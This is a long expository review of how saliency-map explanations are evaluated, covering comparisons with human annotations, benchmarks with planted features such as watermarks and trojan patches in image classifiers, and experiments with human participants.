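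### How far a blind guess gets

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so a map that ignores both the network and the photograph can score well. Zhang and colleagues found that always pointing at the centre scored 69.5 per cent on their everyday photographs, while layer-wise relevance propagation, a published saliency method, scored only 68.1 per cent on one of their networks. On a harder subset, where the objects covered less than a quarter of the image and at least one other kind of object was present, the centre point's score fell to 42.6 per cent. The contrastive method still scored 72.3 per cent on GoogleNet, so the harder subset separates methods from guesses much better.

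Choe and colleagues built a similar baseline for overlap, a smooth bright spot at the centre of every image. They compared it with class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM that computes a map from a network's last feature layer, and with five later methods designed to cover more of the object. The table shows averages over three networks. The scores for ImageNet and CUB, the set of bird photographs, are the percentage of images with a correct box. For OpenImages, which has exact outlines, the score is average precision over all thresholds.

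| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright spot at the centre | 52.5 | 59.7 | 45.8 |
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 |
| Best method for each network | 63.8 | 70.8 | 59.5 |
| Network trained on the tuning annotations | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 |

CAM scores 63.5 per cent on ImageNet, only 11 points more than a fixed spot. On the bird photographs, two thirds of the settings that Choe and colleagues chose at random did worse than the spot.

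The last row concerns a less visible use of annotations. Developers of methods that were supposed to learn from labels alone had chosen thresholds and other settings by checking results on annotated images, sometimes the test images themselves. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of annotated images for tuning, 10 per class for ImageNet and about 5 per class for the birds, and tried 30 random settings for each method. Under these equal conditions, no later method beat CAM by more than 0.2 points on average across all the datasets, although earlier papers had reported gains of up to 13 points on the birds. Training a simple object finder on the same annotations worked better than using them to tune any of the methods.

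Many saliency methods let the user choose a layer, a threshold or an amount of blur. An evaluator who tunes these settings on annotated photographs will favour those that make maps look like objects. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, used separate images to choose which layer to read their maps from, and blurred the gradient maps because that slightly raised their scores. Such changes may have nothing to do with what the network used.

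The marks used for tuning don't have to come from people. *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2024) generated approximate boxes automatically and found them about as good as human boxes for choosing models and thresholds, while choosing by class labels alone led to poor localisation. Automatic boxes reduce annotation work, but choosing with them still favours maps that match objects.

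### Radiologists' outlines

Expert annotators are scarce in medicine, and they do not agree perfectly. For *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays as the ground truth. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the single most representative point of each. The study used the second group's agreement with the first as a benchmark of expert performance against which to compare the saliency maps.

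Saporta and colleagues then scored seven saliency methods against the same outlines. They explained networks in groups of 30, and used only X-rays on which the networks had correctly detected the finding, so that a missed diagnosis would not lower a map's score. Grad-CAM did best overall. In the July 2022 revision of their preprint, Grad-CAM's IoU was on average 26.6 per cent lower than the radiologists' (95 per cent confidence interval 18.1 to 35.0), and its hit rate in the pointing game was 29.4 per cent lower (15.0 to 43.2). The widest IoU gap was for lung lesions, at 76.2 per cent.

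Given one X-ray with a support device, such as a tube, and one without, the networks would rank the pair correctly about 97 per cent of the time. Yet Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on the device in only 35.7 per cent of cases. The networks may have recognised these X-rays by something other than the device, or Grad-CAM may have failed to show that they used it. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether the model or the saliency method is at fault, the same ambiguity as in the baseball bat example. The gap was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. This makes it less likely that the network alone is at fault, since Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and would blur such shapes even if the network used them precisely.

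Grad-CAM scored higher than the second group of radiologists on overlap for two findings, but it was not significantly better at pointing for any finding. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its IoU was 56.1 per cent higher than theirs. This probably reflects how hard it is to define the edges of the affected area, which leads two experts to draw quite different outlines, rather than a better ability to locate consolidation.

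Medical researchers still use these scores to test explanations. *ReViT-RF*, a 2026 study of lung tumours on CT scans, uses IoU and the pointing game to assess the "reliability" of Grad-CAM's explanations, then describes the same scores as showing whether the model finds the relevant nodules. These are separate properties, and the scores measure them together. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, also from 2026, reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a pointing accuracy of 0.91 on 912 CT images. If the tumours are small, a map will rarely hit so many by luck, so such scores are reasonable evidence that the maps find tumours, but weaker evidence that the network relied on the tumours.

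*MedicalPatchNet*, also from 2026, applies the pointing game to a self-explainable patch-based network, using the outlines that Saporta and colleagues released. The network classified images about as well as a conventional one. To the extent that such a network's map shows how it reached its answer, a miss reveals something about the network rather than a fault in the map.

The difficulty is greater when the network may not have learned the concept. *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History* (Schneider, 2026) tests seven saliency methods on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It uses two collections of paintings with boxes around saints, symbols and other details. The best method, CLIP Surgery, found 30.2 per cent of the boxes in one collection and 14.8 per cent in the other at an IoU of 0.5. In the second collection, it found 40.7 per cent of large objects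 but only 2.2 per cent of small ones. A poor map of an ointment jar could be due to the method, or to CLIP not recognising ointment jars.

Schneider's results also depend heavily on how a correct box is defined. In the first collection, Grad-CAM beat its successor Grad-CAM++ by 26.8 per cent to 24.2 per cent when a correct box needed an IoU of at least 0.3, but lost by 7.0 per cent to 11.7 per cent when it needed at least 0.5.

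### Words marked by annotators

For text, annotators highlight the words that support an answer. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) collected seven such datasets in a benchmark called *ERASER*, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and checking factual claims. For methods that select definite passages, one score counts a passage as correct when its IoU with a human passage, measured in words, is above 0.5. Another score compares individual words. Suppose an annotator marks "acting is superb" and the method marks "is superb". The IoU is 2/3, so the passage counts as a match. Both selected words are correct, so precision is 1, and they cover two of the three marked words, so recall is 2/3. F1, the usual way to combine the two, is then 0.8.

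If a method gives every word a score, the benchmark instead measures precision and recall at every threshold and takes the area under the resulting curve. This area is high when the method ranks the words people marked near the top.

DeYoung and colleagues treat agreement with annotators as a measure of plausibility and test faithfulness separately. One of their faithfulness measures, comprehensiveness, is how much the model's probability falls when the top-ranked words are removed. The table compares agreement with comprehensiveness on film reviews and on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Attention weights are numbers in a network that control how much each word contributes to a later step.

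| Word scores | Agreement, reviews | Comprehensiveness, reviews | Agreement, questions | Comprehensiveness, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.606 | 0.080 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.585 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.544 | 0.223 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.594 | 0.072 |

On both tasks, ranking the three methods by agreement with annotators gives the reverse of their ranking by comprehensiveness. On the questions, LIME's scores matched the annotations less well than random scores did, even though removing its top words affected the model most. Attention weights matched the annotations best on five of the seven datasets but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on all seven.

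This is good evidence that agreement with people can't replace a test of faithfulness, but it doesn't prove that LIME is the most faithful method. Distribution shift can distort comprehensiveness scores, and the metric probably favours LIME, which also works by removing words.

Human highlights can also be incomplete, because annotators often stop once they have marked enough to justify the answer. In the film reviews used for validation, the original highlights covered 7.5 per cent of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues asked for all the supporting evidence on a subset, the highlights covered 19.1 per cent. A map loses precision when it marks real evidence that the first annotators skipped.

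### Cost and disagreement

DeYoung and colleagues report what their extra annotations cost. Film reviews took about 5 minutes each, at $8.50 an hour. For long articles on clinical trials, they hired four medical professionals, who took an average of 31 minutes per article at an average cost of $13, or about 65 hours and $1,625 for all 125 articles. For Wikipedia passages, three people annotated each of 199 documents and were paid $1.50 per document. Each document took them 21 minutes on average, so they earned about $4.30 an hour, which DeYoung and colleagues say they did not intend.

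Annotations can be reused for any number of networks and saliency methods, whereas ROAR needs new training runs for each method. But each new kind of data needs new annotations, and one expert per item may not be enough. Only one professional read each clinical article, so there is no measure of how much experts would have agreed.

On the other six datasets, DeYoung and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.62 for the Wikipedia passages to 0.85 for factual claims, although the 0.85 comes from only 24 documents. For several datasets, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks, which overstates agreement between independent people. Even so, the average F1 between one annotator and the majority on the Wikipedia passages was only 0.62, so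 an evaluator should not expect even a very good map to score much higher.

### When marks are a fair standard

Human marks are the right standard when the aim is to locate things. If a hospital uses a map to direct doctors to lesions and the map highlights something else, the system has failed, whether the fault lies in the network or in the map. The methods that Choe and colleagues studied are also meant to locate things, so it is fair to compare their output with human boxes, even though the comparison does not measure faithfulness.

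Comparing a map with people's marks is also fair if independent evidence shows that the network uses the marked region, because the bottom row of the baseball table then doesn't apply. Bhalla and colleagues had such evidence for the noise patches on their X-rays. Kim and colleagues go further by training networks on simulated images designed to produce a known line of reasoning.

For ordinary photographs, *Ablation Path Saliency* defends the pointing game more modestly. Existing methods already score highly, which suggests that classifiers rely largely on the objects themselves, so a useful new method should score about as well. This argument is somewhat convincing where methods clearly beat the centre point, as on Zhang and colleagues' harder subset. But it is partly circular, because it infers what classifiers use from maps whose faithfulness is in question. A method that responds to the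 outlines of objects could also score well without using any information from the classifier. *Ablation Path Saliency* itself advises against making the pointing game the main criterion.

Evaluators can reduce the ambiguity by adding a test that involves the classifier. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) pairs the pointing game with a test of whether the regions a map marks matter to the classifier. If a map for "heron" points at the reeds and altering the reeds changes the output, the map probably missed the heron because the classifier relies on the reeds. If altering them doesn't change the output, the error is more likely to be in the map. The second test requires altered images, so the evaluator again has to decide what to replace the reeds with.

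## Building the right answer into the data

Human annotations are a fair standard for a saliency map when the network relies on the annotated region. An evaluator who controls the training data can ensure this by planting a feature and training the network on a task that requires it. The evaluator then knows where the evidence is and can check whether a map highlights it.

Even an accurate network may not use the planted feature, so a benchmark of this kind needs separate evidence that it does. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues gave dogs and birds backgrounds that matched the label perfectly, and took the background as the right answer. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found it highly accurate on the animals alone, the backgrounds alone and both together. A map that marked the dog would therefore have lost points without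 being wrong.

### Objects pasted into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset called BAM. They cut ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, out of one collection of photographs and pasted them into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, from another. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images. They then trained two networks on the same images, one to name the object and the other to name the scene.

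For each saliency method, they average the scores of the pixels inside the object on each network's map, then subtract the scene network's average from the object network's. A large difference is good. The scene network's average alone would not work, because a map of zeros would seem perfect and methods score on different scales.

Yang and Kim removed either the object or the scene to check what each network used. The table shows accuracy in percent, and random guessing would give 10%.

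| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1 | 94.0 |
| Original scene without the object | 9.7 | 95.5 |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1 | 9.8 |

Every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene contains no information about the object's label. A network that names the object 91 per cent of the time must therefore be using the object. The design is a better guarantee of this than the collapses in accuracy, which Zhou and colleagues say distribution shift might explain.

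Grad-CAM had the largest difference among the saliency maps. Guided backpropagation barely changed, and showed a dog's outline whether or not the network needed the dog.

Yang and Kim also trained ten scene networks on images in which a dog appeared in one kind of scene, in two kinds, and so on up to all ten. A dog that appears only in bamboo forests is a strong clue to the scene, but the clue weakens as dogs appear in more kinds of scene, and it is useless once they appear in all ten. The objection from Zhou and colleagues applies more strongly here, because the bamboo is always enough to identify the forest and a network could ignore the dog. The only evidence that the networks used the dog comes from the removal test. Taking the dog out of the bamboo forests lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points when dogs appeared in up to six kinds of scene, and by at most 2 points when they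 appeared in seven or more. The dog's importance therefore fell mostly in one step rather than gradually, which makes the series less useful for testing whether maps track small differences.

In a third test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's outputs. Most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient still scored the region much higher in over 80 per cent of images. Yang and Kim count these as false positives, which goes a little too far. The dog covers part of the scene, so the output could stay the same because the dog's pixels supply as much evidence as they hide.

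### Removing every other clue

Zhou and colleagues make sure that the network has no alternative to the planted feature:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species.
2. Keep each photograph's label with probability r, and otherwise swap it for the other label.
3. Add an artefact, such as a watermark, to every photograph whose new label is positive.
4. Train a network on the result.
5. Measure what share of a map's total score, ignoring signs, lies in the region where the artefact can appear.

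With r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so the birds don't help predict them. More generally, a network that ignores the artefact has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. Higher accuracy therefore proves that the network uses the artefact, unless it is due to luck, which is easy to rule out. With 200 test images and r = 0.5, a network that ignored the artefact would reach 95 per cent accuracy less than once in 10^40 attempts. This proof doesn't require any altered test images.

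The region has to include every place where the absence of an artefact could be informative. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. A map of a negative image that marks the empty top edge would then be correct, so Zhou and colleagues include both edges in the region.

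They trained 100 networks with five kinds of artefact: blur, dimming, a colour shift, noise and watermarks. Seventy exceeded 95 per cent accuracy, and their maps should have had nearly all their score inside the region. None of the five saliency methods achieved this consistently. SHAP, which divides credit among pixels using a rule from game theory, did best. On average it placed 69 per cent of its score in regions that covered 40 per cent of the image, compared with 40 per cent for a random map. The methods generally detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

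Fainter artefacts are a particular concern because people need the most help with features they can't easily see. The networks used these artefacts just as much as more visible ones, but SHAP placed less of its score on a watermark as the watermark shrank. The other methods showed no consistent trend.

Zhou and colleagues also tested cases in which the bird remains partly useful. Their standard was the Shapley value, the game-theory rule on which SHAP is based, which averages what a feature adds when it comes first and when it comes second. Suppose r = 0.8 and the network is perfect. The bird raises accuracy from 50 to at most 80 per cent if it comes first and adds nothing after the artefact, so its average is at most 15 points. The artefact adds 50 points if it comes first and at least 20 after the bird, so its average is at least 35. The artefact should therefore get at least 70 per cent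 of the credit. Many maps gave it less, but this makes a method inconsistent only if it was presented as following the Shapley rule.

### Rules that involve several objects

A network may combine two clues, such as the hitter and the glove when it recognises a baseball bat, instead of relying on one, such as a watermark. Kim and colleagues simulate this with white shapes on a black background. Each image may contain a large box, a small box and either the letter A, the letter B or no letter, which gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. They train one network for each of seven labelling rules. The simplest rule labels an image 1 if it contains the large box. Another requires both boxes. A conditional rule uses the small box to decide the label if the large box is present, and the letter if it is not.

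Kim and colleagues verify that a network has learned the rule by testing it separately on new images of every combination the rule covers. This is stricter than checking overall accuracy, because a network that had learned a shortcut would fail on the combinations where the shortcut and the rule give different labels. The networks were perfect on every combination for the two single-object rules and at least 90 per cent accurate on every combination for the other five.

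A map passes if more than half of its total score lies on the objects that matter. With the single-object rules, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation did not. For the same rule, scores fell as more irrelevant objects appeared in the image. With the other rules, only one version of layer-wise relevance propagation passed on every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects, and only for the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not tell from its maps which rule the network followed.

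The right answer is less obvious for a conditional rule. Under the rule above, an image with the large box and the letter B, but no small box, has the label 0. The label would still be 0 with a different letter, so Kim and colleagues expect a map to mark only the large box. Thirteen of 15 methods had their lowest score on this combination, and most of them favoured the letter. But the letter would matter if the large box were gone, and some methods are designed to take that into account.

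The Shapley value shows how much credit the letter could reasonably get. The network outputs 1 for the letter alone, 0 for the box alone and 0 for both. Let u be its output for an empty image, which the rule leaves undefined. Adding the letter changes the output by 1 − u if it comes first and by 0 if it comes after the box, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is (1 − u)/2. Adding the box changes the output by −u if it comes first and by −1 if it comes after the letter, so its value is −(1 + u)/2. Ignoring signs, the box's share of the credit is (1 + u)/2, which is at least half for any u between 0 and 1. Methods that gave most of their score to the letter were therefore wrong by this more lenient standard too.

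### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, used 3D graphics software to create 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The software can render the same bird in the same scene without its beak, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose what to fill the gap with. Hesse and colleagues also removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images, so that the network would be familiar with incomplete birds. If the remaining parts fit several species, the network is trained to divide the probability equally among them.

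Hesse and colleagues confirmed that a bird with every part removed can't be classified better than by guessing. An accurate network must therefore use some of the parts, but the design doesn't force it to use any particular one. To find out which parts a network uses, they remove one at a time and record how far the network's raw score for the species falls. They then rank the parts by these drops and compare that ranking with the one from the saliency map.

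The agreement was modest. The best rank correlation was 0.58, for RISE on a vision transformer, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation. On a ResNet-50, integrated gradients reached 0.18 and Grad-CAM 0.10. Many maps were much better at picking out a set of parts sufficient to identify the bird than at showing how much each part mattered. With a ResNet-50, keeping only the parts that integrated gradients marked as important preserved the network's answer 94 per cent of the time.

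Some of the disagreement may come from the standard. Removing one part at a time works well if the parts contribute separately, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge is generally untrue of a real network. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the species, removing either one may change little, and both will seem unimportant even though the network uses both. They reply that most maps also score each part separately. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but a low correlation may then arise because no list of separate scores could describe the network well.

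### Shortcuts and triggers

In these benchmarks, the image contains the planted feature and the evaluator knows what it is. An engineer looking for an unknown flaw has neither advantage. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied that situation in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They tied a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class so the network could learn it as a shortcut.

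They verified reliance by adding the shortcut to images that the network had placed in other classes. If more than 85 per cent moved to the shortcut's class, the network counted as reliant. If fewer than 10 per cent did for every shortcut and class, it counted as normal. Adebayo and colleagues then compared maps from the two kinds of network:

- On images with the shortcut, the reliant network's maps should mark it. They did so for the tag and the stripes, but were less effective for the blur.
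- On the same images, the normal network's maps should look different. They were often similar, which would lead an engineer to suspect a network that ignores the tag.
- On images without the shortcut, the reliant network's maps would have to look unusual to warn an engineer who doesn't know about it. None of the methods could reliably reveal the problem this way.

The false alarms are the strongest evidence against the maps, because in those cases the maps highlight something the network doesn't use. The failure on images without the shortcut is weaker evidence. If a hand X-ray has no tag, both networks may be relying on the bones, and faithful maps of the two would then look alike. This failure shows that maps of ordinary images are a poor way to search for unknown shortcuts, but it doesn't show that the maps are wrong about those images.

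*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the overall conclusion and argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing different types of explanation in this setting. The two positions may be compatible, because a statistical test can detect differences between two sets of maps that an engineer would miss.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted bugs called trojans, in which a trigger makes the network give a chosen label. For example, a smiley emoji patch pasted anywhere in a photograph makes the network label the image "bullfrog". They added each patch to one in 3,000 training images and blurred its edges so that the network would not just learn to detect sharp edges. On new images, the four patch triggers produced the intended label 92 to 98 per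 cent of the time, which confirms that the network responds to them. They then gave 16 saliency methods images that contained a patch and measured the correlation between each map and the patch's outline. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all.

That is a poor result under favourable conditions, but the test is stricter than a user would be. A patch covers 64 × 64 of the image's 224 × 224 pixels, or about 8 per cent. The network might recognise the emoji by its mouth alone, which takes up a fifth of the patch. A map that marks exactly the mouth would then be faithful and would lead anyone to the trigger, but its correlation with the whole patch would be only 0.43.

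The result also depends on the metric. Suppose a map gives every pixel of the patch a value of 1 and every other pixel 0.1. The map correlates perfectly with the outline. But if the evaluator measures the average difference from a correct map of ones and zeros, its error is 0.092, which is worse than the 0.082 for a blank map. A fairer test of whether a map can expose a trigger would be to check whether its strongest region lies on the patch, or whether people who see the map can identify the trigger.

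### When the planted answer is wrong

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) describes five ways a planted answer can mislead in tests on networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. Evaluators often plant a pattern of lines that determines the label and expect the explanation to recover it. All five pitfalls arise because the network doesn't use the planted lines. With two classes, for instance, a network may learn to recognise the pattern for one and answer with the other by default. No lines then support the default answer, so an explanation that omits the second pattern is correct. Redundant patterns also cause problems, because the network may need only one of them.

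The benchmarks differ in how well they guard against this. Zhou and colleagues handle the default answer by including the places where an artefact is missing, and they penalise a map only for what it marks outside the region. Their test therefore still works if a network uses just one corner of a watermark. Casper and colleagues expect a map to match the whole patch, so a faithful map would score lower if the network used only part of it.

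### Should a map mark a suppressor?

The hardest case is a suppressor, an input that helps the network only by cancelling noise, like x2 in the two-number example. Suppose a network estimates how dense a lung is from its brightness on an X-ray, but that brightness also depends on the strength of the exposure. A blank corner of the film shows the exposure alone. If the lung has brightness 7 and the corner has brightness 2, the network subtracts and gets 5.

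Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022), in *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables*, propose that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. By this standard, marking a suppressor as important is an error. They built simple data that included suppressors and in which they knew every association, then tested a range of methods, including LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation. Most of the methods failed to distinguish the important features from the suppressors.

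Their position depends on how people read a map. A doctor who sees a bright corner may conclude that something there indicates disease, and a scientist looking for signs of an illness might waste years studying it. If readers assume a marked feature is related to the label, a map that marks a suppressor misleads them. The method of Kindermans and colleagues, which gives x2 a score of zero, fits this view.

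The opposing view is that a faithful map should mark the corner because the network uses it. If the hospital started cropping its films and filling the corner with black, the network would subtract 0 and output a density of 7 for the same lung. An engineer whose map left out the corner would have no warning of this.

Both sides can agree on every fact about the data and the network, so the experiments can't settle the dispute. As with x2, they disagree about whether a map should show where the data hold evidence or what the network uses, and faithfulness concerns what the network uses. The doctor's misreading is still a danger, but explaining what the scores mean is a better remedy than hiding an input that the network uses.

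Suppressors are also a problem for Zhou and colleagues' design. They say that pixels outside the region where an artefact can appear cannot contribute to the network's high accuracy. That is plausible for a watermark, but another of their artefacts dims the centre of a photograph. A network could detect this more reliably by comparing the centre with the edges, since the whole photograph may have been dark to begin with. The edges are useless alone because the labels are random, but they help in combination with the centre. A faithful map might therefore mark the edges and lose points. This may partly explain the low scores for dimming and colour shifts, though not for watermarks.

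### What the benchmarks cost

Building the data and training the networks takes most of the work. Unlike ROAR, these benchmarks need no further training to test another saliency method.

| Benchmark | Data | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and Kim | 100,000 composites, plus ten sets of 10,000 | Two main networks and a series of ten, each on one GPU |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2,000 training photographs for each pair of species | 320 networks for the image experiments |
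| Kim and colleagues | 16,000 to 150,000 simulated images for each rule | Seven small networks for the main results, on one consumer GPU |
| Hesse and colleagues | 50,500 rendered images, from 26 hand-made parts | Seven network designs, each trained twice, on one GPU |
| Casper and colleagues | ImageNet with a small share of images altered | Two further passes through the training set |

Slow saliency methods add to the computing time. Hesse and colleagues estimate that evaluating RISE on 2,500 images would take about 50 hours on an A100, a powerful data-centre GPU, which is partly why they use only 500 test images.

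### From planted features to natural ones

All these tests rely on evidence, such as a box or a watermark, that is much simpler than the evidence in a real photograph. Yang and Kim accept that a good result on BAM doesn't guarantee correct maps of natural images, but they argue that a method which fails an easy test is also likely to fail harder ones. Kim and colleagues similarly regard their scores as a rough upper limit on how well a method would do in practice.

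Some evidence supports this. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, scores fell, and even with the single-object rules every method's worst result was far below the pass mark. Hesse and colleagues tried real backgrounds and textured parts, but their results hardly changed because the networks learned to ignore the additions. Neither experiment suggests that realism makes the task easier.

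The reply holds only if the planted case is easier in every way that affects the method, and sometimes it isn't. Grad-CAM produces coarse maps, so it may miss the small 4-by-4-pixel box in the simulations and still do well on a heron that fills half the photograph. Hesse and colleagues suspect that Grad-CAM and RISE scored poorly on some of their tests because the birds' parts are fairly small. A failure on a planted feature is therefore good evidence against using the method for features of that size and kind, and weaker evidence against using it for others.

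More natural features are also harder to plant. Casper and colleagues trained their network to label any photograph containing a fork "cicada", and planted three other everyday objects in the same way. These triggers worked only 31 to 43 per cent of the time, compared with at least 92 per cent for the patches. By Adebayo and colleagues' threshold, the network would not count as reliant on any of the four objects, so a map that failed to mark the fork might be right.

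Results also depend on the network. Hesse and colleagues combine their tests into an overall score between 0 and 1, and Grad-CAM's was 0.86 on VGG16, 0.69 on ResNet-50 and 0.66 on a vision transformer. A published ranking may therefore not hold for the network an engineer wants to explain. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before using a saliency method on the real model, the developer train models guaranteed to use a known feature and check that the method finds it.

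## Testing maps on people

A saliency map can highlight a planted watermark and still be useless to an engineer who can't interpret it. Most maps are made for people to read, so some evaluators test them in experiments with human participants. Such experiments are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) identified 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128, or 0.7 per cent, reported a study with people. The count covers every kind of explanation, not only saliency maps. A keyword search misses some studies, but it would have to miss a great many for the true share to be much higher.

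The experiments set very different tasks, and a good result means something different on each.

| Task | What participants do | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Say how clear, sufficient or trustworthy a map is | People approve of the map |
| Identification | Say which object or concept the map points to | People can read a message from the map |
| Forward simulation | Study maps, then predict the network's output on new inputs | The maps taught people something about how the network behaves |
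| Assisted decision | Do a job, such as diagnosis, with the network's output and a map | The maps improve people's decisions |

### Ratings

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision to rate gradient maps from three kinds of network. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly to increase the network's error as much as possible. The third had adversarial training and a layer that blurs the network's internal features. Each student saw 60 maps in random order, without knowing which network had produced them, and rated each from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

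The images came from CIFAR-10 and from FMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table shows the ratings alongside the networks' accuracy on unaltered images, in per cent.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Accuracy, FMNIST | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |

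Bhusal and colleagues conclude that blurring produces explanations that people find more sufficient and trustworthy. The ratings support this, but the students least trusted the networks that were right most often. The other networks resist deliberate attacks much better, but a map of an ordinary image doesn't show this.

The students seem to have judged the maps by appearance, since their comments called the ordinary network's maps too noisy and praised the blurred network's maps for matching the object. But every map in the study was the gradient of the network it described, so noise did not make a map wrong. A network whose output changes erratically from pixel to pixel should have a noisy gradient map. The gradient maps' scores on ROAD, a removal test that needs no retraining, also differed by no more than 0.04 between networks on these two datasets.

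People can also find an explanation convincing when the prediction is wrong. For *HIVE*, a framework for testing visual explanations on people, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) tested four methods, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 participants. The participants found about 60 per cent of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that the network is right. The explanations may still have been faithful, because a network can look at the right part of a bird and name the wrong species.

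### Saying what the model attended to

An identification task has a right answer, so participants can get it wrong even if they like the map. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) included one in its study of TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive a network is to a concept such as "striped". The researchers wrote captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained networks to name the object. The caption was always correct in one version of the data and always a random word in another. They then tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, they concluded that the network had relied more on the picture than on the caption.

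Fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at maps from these two versions. Each worker did six tasks, one for each combination of the three objects and two saliency methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

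Workers correctly identified the more important concept from the maps 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Fifty workers did six tasks each, and the standard error for 300 judgements is about 3 percentage points, so the result is indistinguishable from guessing. Workers were also about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Whenever one of the two saliency methods conveyed the right concept, the other did not.

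The right answer is less certain for the network with correct captions, because it could have used the picture and the caption equally and still have done well without captions. For the network with random captions, the right answer is clear, because only the picture carried information about the label. Yet workers looking at that network's maps for "cab" saw no difference in importance between picture and caption. They didn't learn from the maps that the picture mattered more, but the experiment doesn't show whether the maps were wrong or the workers misread them.

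Bilgiç, Caramiaux and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Hallucinations*, tested 200 people on heatmaps from models such as CLIP, which show which parts of a photograph match a word. Each photograph contained at least two kinds of object, such as a dog and a horse. The word was hidden from participants and named either one of those objects or something absent, such as "sheep". Participants chose either object or "None of them" as the class the model was focusing on, and rated their confidence. They then learned the answer and rated how well the map had conveyed it.

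The experiment compared five saliency methods with and without a correction that removes what the hidden word's numerical representation shares with those of other words. The representations of "dog" and "sheep" overlap, for instance, so an uncorrected map for "sheep" may highlight a dog. The correction improved participants' accuracy, confidence and trust ratings.

Their score depends on the word typed into the model, not on what the model used. Suppose CLIP responds to "sheep" because of a dog's woolly coat. A faithful map would mark the dog, the participant would answer "dog", and the study would count the answer as wrong. Bilgiç and colleagues would call that map a hallucination, but it could accurately show the model's error. The correction also had an advantage in this experiment because the words it used for each photograph, naming the two objects present and one that was absent, closely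 matched the choice the participants faced. That makes the maps easier to tell apart in the quiz, but someone looking for an unknown flaw would not know which words to supply.

*SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier of facial expressions with line drawings instead of heat maps. Participants saw a drawing, a saliency map or a photograph for as little as 33 milliseconds, then judged which of six expressions it conveyed. The classifier's label counted as the right answer. Plain saliency maps did worst, which is unsurprising because they show only coloured blobs on an empty background. At the shortest duration, an outline traced from landmarks on the face did better than the photograph, even though it was drawn without the classifier and so contained no information about it.

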